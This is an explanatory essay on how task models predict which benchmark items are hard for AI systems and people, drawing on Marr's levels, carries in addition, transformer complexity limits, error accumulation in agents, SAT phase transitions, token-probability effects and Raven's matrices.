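# How task models explain benchmark difficulty in AI, and what a benchmark pass shows

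## What a task model is and the two questions it answers

Researchers score artificial intelligence (AI) systems on benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers. Each problem is called an item. One prominent benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), for which the researcher François Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. A pass is a score at or above a stated level, on one item or on a whole benchmark. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a 2024 contest that offered $600,000 for a program that solved at least 84% of a secret set of 100 ARC puzzles. No entry reached that level. Soon afterwards, a pre-release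 version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on a different set of 100.

Such a score records how many puzzles a system solved. To explain why it solved some and missed others, we need a description of what the puzzles require. A task model is a formal description of an item's inputs, its correct outputs and the steps or constraints that connect them, detailed enough to predict which items are harder or which errors will occur. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) made the case for such models in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* by comparing AI with aircraft design. An aeronautics engineer can change the wind speed or the descent angle in a simulation and knows what the change means for an airplane. They argued that AI researchers chose their tasks case by case and had no comparable parameters to vary, so they could not relate a result on one task to a result on another.

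Some recent benchmarks have such parameters. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a program that puts *n* people in a random order. The program prints the *n* − 1 comparisons between neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob") in shuffled order, followed by a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The rule for a correct answer is the same for any *n*, so *n* can serve as a difficulty variable, a measurable feature of items that should change the success rate if the task model is right. The mean accuracy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell from 98.3% with four people to 73.1% with 1,024. The later GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, averaged above 99% over the same range.

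A line of 1,024 people also takes a very long text to describe, and reading a long text is a different ability from putting people in order. An auxiliary demand is anything an item requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, take the idea from research on young children and illustrate it with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas turning a sum into a word problem adds reading without changing the arithmetic.

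Jiang and Zhai also point out that their questions allow a shortcut, a procedure that gives correct answers on the benchmark's items but fails on other items of the same task. Suppose that Amy, Bob, Cat and Dan stand in line in that order. Amy is at the front, so she appears in only one comparison, and she is in front in it. A system asked whether Amy is in front of Dan can find that comparison, see that Amy is in front, and correctly answer "yes" without working out the order. The same system may wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Cat is in front of Bob, because it may find "Cat is in front of Dan".

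### Marr's three levels

The shortcut and the full reconstruction of the line are two procedures for the same task. Cognitive scientists often distinguish tasks from procedures using a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in his 1982 book *Vision*, with a supermarket cash register as the example.

The computational level covers what a device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are rung up in a different order or split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition mathematically. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits and add from right to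 left, carrying when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical form, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil the way a register does with transistors.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A task model belongs to the computational level, since it describes what counts as a correct answer and why. A mechanism consists of the representations and procedure a system uses to produce its answers, and it belongs to the algorithmic level. Many mechanisms can fit one task model, and Marr observed that they tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Experiments on human vision convinced Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their 1976 procedure for matching the images from the two eyes, so they replaced the procedure but kept their account of the task.

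Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to the systems behind chatbots. They place the training objective (predicting the next word or part of a word) at the computational level, look for procedures in patterns of error, and treat the artificial neurons as the implementation. One of their examples shows that a sensible task model can miss what makes an item hard. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. An ordinary description of counting would not explain this gap, which Ku and colleagues attribute to how often the two numbers occur in the model's training text.

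### Competence and performance

Marr likened his computational level to Chomsky's idea of linguistic competence. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Real speech contains false starts and slips, partly because of limited memory and wandering attention, so it reflects the speaker's knowledge only indirectly. Chomsky also warned against treating a grammar as a model of a speaker, because a grammar assigns a structure to a sentence without specifying how anyone produces it.

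An AI system's competence is what it can do in principle, and its performance is what it does when tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single success or failure does not establish whether a system has a capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives three reasons a model might perform below its competence, taken from the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf: auxiliary demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

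Hu and Frank measured the effect of auxiliary demands on 13 openly available models. In one experiment, they tested whether models could tell a grammatical sentence ("Rachelle had bought that chair") from an ungrammatical one ("Rachelle had bought that chairs"). They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences, and separately asked the model in a prompt which sentence was more correct. Models generally scored higher when tested by probabilities, even though their knowledge of grammar was the same under both methods. The gap tended to narrow as models grew, although it stayed fairly flat in two of the five model families. These models were small by current standards and had no training in following instructions, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

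Jiang and Zhai treat competence as a claim about a whole family of problems governed by one rule, including instances larger than any in the test. Failures on a finite test can refute that claim, but success supports it only for the part of the family that the test covered.

### Two ways to add

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, few enough to check every one. One device could store all of them in a lookup table and read off the answer. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Artificial Addition* describes an imaginary world whose pocket calculators work this way.) A second device could add column by column. It adds the units, writes down the last digit of the result, carries a 1 if the result is 10 or more, and then does the same with the tens. It needs only the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying. If both devices work without error, they give identical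 answers to all 10,000 sums.

The column device does more work for some sums than for others. For 42 + 31, it adds 2 and 1, then 4 and 3, and carries nothing. For 67 + 58, it gets 15 in the units column and carries 1, then gets 12 in the tens column and carries again. Of the 10,000 sums, 3,025 need no carry, 4,500 need one and 2,475 need two.

To predict difficulty from carries, we must also assume that each step takes time or risks an error. Suppose the device gets each column right with probability 0.99 and each carry right with probability 0.95, independently. Its success rate on a sum with *k* carries is then 0.99² × 0.95ᵏ, or about 98% for 42 + 31 and 88% for 67 + 58. With the lookup table, there is no reason to expect a difference if every entry is equally quick and reliable to read.

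Carrying makes sums harder for people. *Word problems*, a review of research on school mathematics, gives the example of 14 + 9 and 11 + 12. Both make 23, but sums like the first, with a carry, take children and adults longer and produce more errors. *School based working memory training* describes a test for children that groups two-digit sums by whether they need no carry, one carry or two. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* (Artemenko and Avcil, 2026) reports an experiment with children, younger adults and older adults, in which problems with a carry, or with a borrow in subtraction, took 1,814 milliseconds longer on average.

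Three-digit sums distinguish the two devices. The column device adds 342 + 131 by repeating its procedure once more, while the table has no entry for it. Extending the table to 999 would take a million entries, and four-digit sums would still distinguish the two. Tables of this kind soon become physically impossible. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), considers adding twenty ten-digit numbers, which would require a table with 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

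### Difficulty and mechanism

The example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the task model predicts which items are hard. The second is whether a pass shows which procedure the system used.

A pass on the 10,000 two-digit sums does not show which mechanism a system uses, since both devices earn a perfect score. Formal proofs extend this point well beyond addition. Difficulty may not reveal the mechanism either. A system could be slower or less accurate on 67 + 58 than on 42 + 31, as column addition predicts, without carrying.

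This does not follow, because other procedures make the same prediction. Butterworth and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Widaman and colleagues, in which the product of the two numbers best predicted how long people took to check a simple addition. Widaman and colleagues proposed that people search a mental table for the answer, so that finding 5 + 3 involves a region of 5 × 3 cells. If the same idea applies to two-digit numbers, 42 + 31 involves 1,302 cells and 67 + 58 involves 3,886. A searched table therefore also makes 67 + 58 the harder sum. Distinguishing it from column addition requires diagnostic items, on which two candidate mechanisms give different answers or different error rates. The sums 17 + 15 and 54 + 45 are suitable because the two mechanisms rank their difficulty in opposite orders.

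| Sum | Carries in column addition | Cells in a searched table | Look-ups in an equal-access table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 31 | 0 | 1,302 | 1 |
| 67 + 58 | 2 | 3,886 | 1 |
| 17 + 15 | 1 | 255 | 1 |
| 54 + 45 | 0 | 2,430 | 1 |
| 342 + 131 | 0 | no entry | no entry |

Real data on people show the same ambiguity. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, timed adults on 96 additions and found the usual delay on sums with a carry. But response times also rose steadily with the sum of the unit digits, whether or not there was a carry. After accounting for that sum and two other features, they found that the carry explained no significant further variation. The two variables are hard to separate because a carry from the units occurs exactly when the unit digits add up to 10 or more. Artemenko and Avcil, using a different set of problems, found that both mattered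 in all three of their age groups. So it is clear that people slow down on sums with a carry, but less clear why. They may not even all use the same procedure. According to the review *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, people variously count, transform the problem or retrieve the answer from memory.

A failed prediction is also inconclusive. Column addition works in binary too, where 42 + 31 takes five carries and 67 + 58 takes one. A system that found 42 + 31 harder could still be adding by columns in binary.

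Mitchell's group studied the question of mechanism in AI systems, using a simpler version of ARC. They asked o3 and two other reasoning models to produce the answer grid and state the rule they had applied. When the grid was correct, about 70% of the models' rules were the ones the puzzle's designer had intended, compared with about 90% of people's. Some of the models' unintended rules used the numbers that encode the colours, which the designer had meant to be irrelevant. A stated rule is only rough evidence of what a model did, though in this study the rules almost always matched the grids, including the incorrect grids.

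This matters for judging AI systems because people usually want to know how a system will do on items nobody has tried yet. A score supports a forecast about new items only if one knows what produced it. A perfect score on two-digit sums is a good reason to expect correct three-digit sums from the column device, but no reason to expect them from the table.

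## What mathematics predicts about which tasks are hard

The number of carries is a difficulty variable for one kind of problem, but other mathematical variables apply to many kinds. Four of them are the length of the chain of dependent steps in an item, the number of chances for error, the amount of search required, and how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. Each is based on assumptions about the system taking the test, so a prediction may hold for one system and fail for another.

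### Dependent steps

Most chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). A transformer passes the tokens through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of processing before producing each token, whether the question is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

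This design is awkward for tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. Following the cups one swap at a time takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A parallel machine can work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, and then combine those results in pairs. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

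Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits in each of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers with far more bits than any practical system could use.

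Complexity theorists widely conjecture that tracking five cups through a series of rearrangements lies outside TC⁰, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes. If they are right, no transformer that answers at once can do this correctly for arbitrarily long series, however well its developers train it. With four cups the problem is in TC⁰, so the theorem sets no such limit. Under similar conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that solving systems of linear equations and several forms of planning and logical reasoning are also out of reach.

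The limit applies only to answering at once. A model can also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back as it goes. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, using a slightly generalized transformer:

- If the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
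- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of a limited number of states. The cup problem needs 120 states, one for each possible order of the cups.
- If it grows as a power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

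*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) states that most modern language models use intermediate reasoning of this kind. The length of the chain should matter mainly when these models don't have enough space, or aren't allowed, to write enough steps.

These worst-case theorems address whether any setting of a model's weights would give the right answer on every input, including extremely long ones. They do not show that training finds such weights when they exist, or how often a model fails on typical items of ordinary length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) illustrates how loose the limit can be. Complexity theorists believe that deciding whether a path connects two points in a network also lies outside TC⁰, but a transformer with *d* layers and suitable weights can solve this problem for inputs of length up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2). With 60 layers, that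 is about a million, so the theorem would not explain why a model of that depth fails on a network of 50 points.

### Errors that accumulate

A system that can carry out every step of a task may still fail because it makes a mistake on at least one of them. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. It then completes an *n*-step task with probability *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

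If *p* is 0.99, the system completes 100 steps 37% of the time. Its success rate falls to 50% when *pⁿ* = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, or about 69 steps. If *p* is 0.999, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and reaches the 50% point at about 693 steps. When errors are rare, the 50% point is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a system with a tenth of the errors has a 50% success rate on tasks about ten times as long.

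Steady progress can therefore look sudden. On a benchmark of 500-step items, raising the success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.999 would increase the score from less than 1% to 61%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to agents, AI systems that take many actions to complete a task. Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so Ord measured a task's length by how long it takes a person. He used results from the research organization METR, which estimates an agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human minute of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks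 of about 19 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. It predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% lengths at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths, which fits a constant rate somewhat less well.

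Agents can notice and repair their errors. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and saw that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which often repeated the action that failed. But repair does not by itself change the form of the curve. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten errors before moving on. Its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, so its 50% point moves from 69 steps to 693, but its success rate is still *pⁿ* with a higher *p*. The form changes if the chance of repair varies during the task, for instance because a test near the end exposes mistakes from the beginning.

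People's results did depart from the constant rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but he also pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate for agents as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ). With *k* = 1 this is the half-life model, and with *k* below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

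The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. With *k* = 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under the constant rate. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the task lengths at which the two predict 99% success can differ by a factor of 20.

Curves of this kind cannot show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error per step on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 63% on ten-step tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, this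 would imply 39% on 20-step tasks, but the actual average is 47%. The failure rate seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy half.

Zhao also tested the *pⁿ* model's assumption that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In each problem, a language model started from a given digit, multiplied it by one listed number and added another, then repeated this with the result. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, and the shorter version was always the first half of the longer one. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap at twice these lengths.

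Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the question, which are an auxiliary demand. Both models are small, and Zhao used only one kind of task, so the effect may differ in size in leading systems. Still, the result shows that *p* can depend on *n*. When it does, a success rate measured on short tasks gives too optimistic a forecast for long ones.

### Search

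Some problems have answers that are easy to check and hard to find. In the satisfiability problem, a solver must set variables to true or false so that every constraint holds, or report that this is impossible. In 3-SAT, each constraint offers three ways to satisfy it, one for each of three variables. For example, Jay may be content if the table orders nachos, orders ratatouille, or does not order pie.

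A constraint on three different variables rules out one eighth of all the ways to set them. With *n* variables and *m* random constraints, the average number of solutions is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. For 100 variables, this is about 3 × 10¹⁸ with 200 constraints and 0.00002 with 600. Problems with few constraints are easy because they have many solutions, and those with many are easy because solving programs soon find a contradiction. Random problems are hardest in between, at around 4.27 constraints per variable, where about half have a solution and standard solving programs take much longer than on either side.

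An AI system's accuracy should fall and then recover as constraints are added, even though the problem keeps getting longer. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* with about 5,000 random problems presented as menu puzzles like Jay's. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 all showed the predicted dip, doing well on both sides of the hard region but falling to around 10% accuracy within it. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better in the hard region than the other four did in the easy ones. Its written reasoning often resembled the steps of a solving program that tries a value, runs into a contradiction and goes back.

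These problems had at most ten variables, which allow only 1,024 combinations. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) reports a different result for larger problems. It used 75 variables and 320 problems at each of five ratios between 3.5 and 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, so their accuracy fell from close to 100% at the lowest ratio, where almost every problem has a solution, to close to zero at the highest ratios, where almost none has, and did not recover. GPT-5 said "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but its answers changed later and more gradually than the correct answers did.

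Zhang and colleagues made pairs of problems that differed by one small edit, so that one had a solution and the other did not. A model scored only if it classified both correctly, so it could not benefit from favouring one answer. GPT-5 scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables and 35% on pairs with 50 variables, although only about a fifth of its runs with 50 variables finished in time.

A dip near 4.27 is also ambiguous because the ratio is visible in the text, so a model could react to the number of constraints without doing any search. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) separated the two using pairs of formula families that have almost the same ratio and no solutions. A solving program ran into up to 51 times as many dead ends on one family in a pair as on the other.

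The three language models that Verma tested did not consistently score higher on the family of formulas that was easier for the program. Llama 3.3 scored 20 percentage points higher on that family and Mistral Large 3 scored 17 points higher, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 32 points lower. On average, the difference was less than two points. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the constraints, which leaves the logic unchanged, Llama 3.3's accuracy on one set of formulas fell from 100% to 7%.

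The account's weak point is that a problem's difficulty depends on the method used to solve it. The peak in difficulty at 4.27 applies to methods that search by trial and backtracking. DeepSeek R1 seems to have used a similar method, so we can reasonably expect the peak to affect it. We have little reason to expect the same of a model that judges by the wording or length of the text. An agent that can run programs might avoid the difficulty for problems of these sizes by calling a standard solver, and Hazra and colleagues recommend combining language models with such tools.

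### The probability of the answer

The last of the four accounts starts from the main training objective of language models, which is to predict the next token in text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this would leave traces even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for next-token prediction.)

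The argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second how common the output is in general. If only one output fits, the second factor should make no difference, but a model's estimates rarely rule out all the others. Suppose a model is decoding a secret message and has two candidates left, and its estimate of the first factor is nine times higher for the correct one. If the wrong one is 20 times more common in ordinary writing, it scores higher overall, by 20 to 9.

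McCoy and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 11 tasks. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. To decode it, one moves every letter back by the same number, and the words of the message make no difference to the procedure. They prepared three sets of 100 sentences:

- The high-probability sentences came from a news site ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?").
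- For the medium-probability sentences, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?").
- For the low-probability sentences, they shuffled the words of the medium set, leaving the first and last in place.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly and 13% of the low-probability ones. The gap was similar when it had to reverse the order of a list of words, at 97% and 53%. Ku and colleagues describe a difference between counting to 30 and counting to 29 that comes from the same research.

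Task frequency mattered too. A shift of 13 places is a common way to hide spoilers in online forums, and it appears about 60 times as often in internet text as a shift of two places. Both models did much better with 13, although the two shifts are equally complicated. They also did better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

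These models are now of historical interest, and they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. It did far better than they did on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

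Where o1-preview made almost no errors, the effect sometimes appeared in how much it reasoned. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. On two tasks, harder items also brought back a gap in accuracy between the common and rare versions. One was sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, which was made harder by using only words that begin with "i".

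The figures for o1-preview are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the models of late 2026. The account predicts which items are harder, but not by how much, and once a model gets every item right, its accuracy no longer differs between them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some items are harder than others for language models, not that any are impossible.

### The shortest solution

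A more general definition of difficulty applies to any kind of task. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, defines it as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy, where a policy is a procedure for the whole task. The idea goes back to a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973.

Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and gives each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a program is *L* bits long and needs *t* steps to produce and check its answer, the search finds it after roughly 2ᴸ × *t* steps. The base-2 logarithm of this is *L* + log *t*, so adding one bit to the program lengthens the search as much as doubling its running time.

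The previous section's table of 10,000 sums takes about 80,000 bits to write down, at eight bits per answer. If a program for column addition takes 1,000 bits and runs for 100 steps, its difficulty is about 1,007, compared with at least 80,000 for the table. Column addition is therefore by far the easier procedure to find. But for a single sum such as 67 + 58, the shortest program might just print "125". This is one reason to define difficulty by a policy for the whole task rather than by the answer to one item.

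Difficulty in this sense measures how hard a procedure is to discover, which can be very different from how hard it is to carry out. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, has a short rule that generates very long solutions, so it is easy to solve in principle, but there are many chances to make an error. The definition is also hard to use because nobody knows the shortest acceptable program for most tasks, and its length depends on the programming language. A trained system may also have learned the procedure already, in which case the difficulty of finding it from scratch does little to predict how the system will do on the test.

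### One item, different predictions

The four accounts can conflict on the same item. Suppose five cups carry the letters A, E, M, S and T, and a model must give their final order after a list of 60 swaps. Suppose the model follows each swap correctly with probability 0.995.

| Change to the item | Dependent steps | Step errors | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 swaps instead of 60 | Harder if the model must answer at once | Harder: 55% success instead of 74% | No change |
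| The model may write down the order after every swap | Removes the limit on long lists | Easier only if writing makes each step more reliable | No change |
| The final order spells STEAM instead of TMSEA | No change | No change | Easier |

The search account predicts no difference in any of these cases, because following a list of swaps requires no search. The account would apply if the question gave the final order and asked which of the listed swaps to leave out.

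If accuracy falls as the list gets longer, the cause could be either the limit on dependent steps or the accumulation of errors. Letting the model write down the order after every swap helps tell them apart. The limit on dependent steps is the likelier cause if the decline then disappears, while a decline that continues at a steady rate per swap points to accumulating errors. Zhao's experiments suggest also comparing accuracy on the first 60 swaps when the list ends there and when it runs to 120. If accuracy on those swaps is lower with the longer list, part of the decline comes from the length of the question.

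## How task models explained difficulty in human tests and puzzles

Predicting errors from the features of test items began in psychology, where researchers could check a prediction against people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and solution times as well as their answers.

### Raven's matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test without words. Each item is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right cell empty, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from eight options. In one easy item, every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square in some order. Lines cross each figure, and in every row they are dark on one figure, striped on another and clear on the third. The lines are vertical in the first row, horizontal in the second and slanted in the third. The third row already has a triangle and a diamond, with striped and clear lines, so the missing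 figure is a square with dark slanted lines.

All the items look much like this one, but they differ enormously in difficulty. Among 2,256 British adults who took an advanced version in the 1960s, almost everyone solved the first items and very few solved the last. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, set out to explain the difference. They found that five kinds of rule covered almost all the items:

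- Constant in a row: a feature stays the same across the row, like the direction of the lines above.
- Progression: a feature changes in equal steps, such as one square, two squares, three squares.
- Addition or subtraction: the figures in two cells combine to make the third.
- Distribution of three values: the same three values appear in every row, like the diamond, triangle and square.
- Distribution of two values: a figure appears in two cells of the row and is absent from the other.

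Twelve students at Carnegie Mellon University worked through 34 items while thinking aloud, and a camera tracked where they looked. They got 31% of the items wrong on average. The number of rules in an item, not counting constant rules, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates among the 32 items that fitted the scheme. The students missed 16% of items with one rule and 59% of items with three or four.

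The number of rules may not fully explain this increase. Many items with several rules also make it hard to tell which figures belong together. One item contains rectangles, curves and straight lines, which people naturally group by shape, but the rules only work if one groups the figures by whether they are horizontal or vertical. On items with misleading or ambiguous groupings, the students' comments showed trouble grouping the figures in 74% of the errors. Where the grouping was clear, a second rule seems to have added little difficulty. The students missed 29% of items with one distribution of three values and 29% of items with two. In a second experiment, in which 22 students worked silently and explained their answers afterwards, the error rates were 25% and 21%.

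The recordings showed more directly how the students worked. On items with two rules, they typically stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later. With three rules, the gaps were close to 24 seconds. They scanned a whole row or column 7 times on items with one rule, 11 times with two and 25 times with three. With more rules, they also looked back and forth between pairs of cells more often, but each comparison took about the same number of glances. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people find the rules one at a time, through many comparisons that stay simple even when the item is complicated.

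Carpenter and colleagues built this procedure into two computer programs. The first, FAIRAVEN, could use four of the five kinds of rule and solved 23 of the 34 items, which was also the students' median score. The second, BETTERAVEN, could also use the fifth kind, the distribution of two values. It worked on one rule at a time, kept a record of its goals and could go back when a guess failed. It solved 32 items, about as many as the best student. When they altered BETTERAVEN so that any rules beyond the third displaced part of its record of goals, it solved 11 fewer items than the unaltered program. A version with room for five rules solved only four fewer.

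Unlike the students, the programs received written descriptions of the figures instead of pictures, along with a list of the possible rules. FAIRAVEN missed none of the easier items and 90% of the harder ones, while students with scores near the median missed 17% and 70%. BETTERAVEN took the same number of processing cycles to find each rule whether an item had two rules or three, but the students took more than twice as long per rule when there were three. The programs therefore show that the proposed procedure can produce roughly the right scores, but the evidence that people use something like it comes mainly from the recordings.

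### Relational complexity

Counting rules works for matrices, but most reasoning problems do not divide so neatly into rules. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed a more general measure called relational complexity, which is the number of variables a person must consider together to carry out a step in reasoning.

If you choose a restaurant according to how much money you have, the choice relates two variables, money and restaurant, so its complexity is 2. Now suppose you also spend more on important occasions, though mainly when you have plenty of money, and that hunger makes you extravagant unless you are really poor. The effect of money now depends on how important the occasion is and how hungry you are, so the choice relates four variables and its complexity is 4.

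The measure applies to the hardest single step and ignores the number of steps. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is simple. A short question can be surprisingly hard, such as "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The answer is Wednesday. Everyone knows the order of the days, but each part of the first clause is difficult to understand without the rest.

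Halford and colleagues concluded from research on working memory that adults can handle about one relation among four variables at a time. They called this a soft limit. People can get around it by splitting a problem into smaller steps or by combining several variables into one, as when distance and time become speed. But combining variables hides how each one contributes, so someone who thinks only of speed loses sight of the roles of distance and time.

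*To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough* (1998), a commentary published with the article, objected that relational complexity leaves out part of what makes a task demanding, and gave counterexamples from problems about proportions, balance scales and the Tower of Hanoi. Halford and colleagues had already accepted that expertise, memory and problem-solving skill matter too, so the objection applies most strongly where they use complexity alone to explain which tasks children can do.

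It is also hard to decide what to count. The count depends on whether people process variables in parallel or serially, and Heath and Hayes (1998) raised the problem of telling the two apart. If someone works out the effect of money and importance first and then adjusts for hunger, no single step involves all four variables. Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity by the least demanding strategy available to people, and they say that identifying this strategy may require experiments. The count therefore cannot be determined from the item alone, and a count based on human strategies may be wrong for another solver, such as an AI system.

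Phillips, one of the theory's creators, saw this weakness and warned in *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks* that a lack of formal analysis of what tasks require threatened to undermine the theory. The theory holds that children under five can relate only two variables at a time. This would explain why they struggle to infer that Amy is taller than Cat from the facts that Amy is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, since they must put three people in order at once.

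### The same problem under different stories

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, on one of them, a stack of disks that get smaller toward the top. The aim is to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move a stack of *n* disks, the solver must move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore twice the minimum for *n* − 1 disks, plus one. This comes to 2ⁿ − 1, or 7 moves for three disks, 15 for four and 127 for seven.

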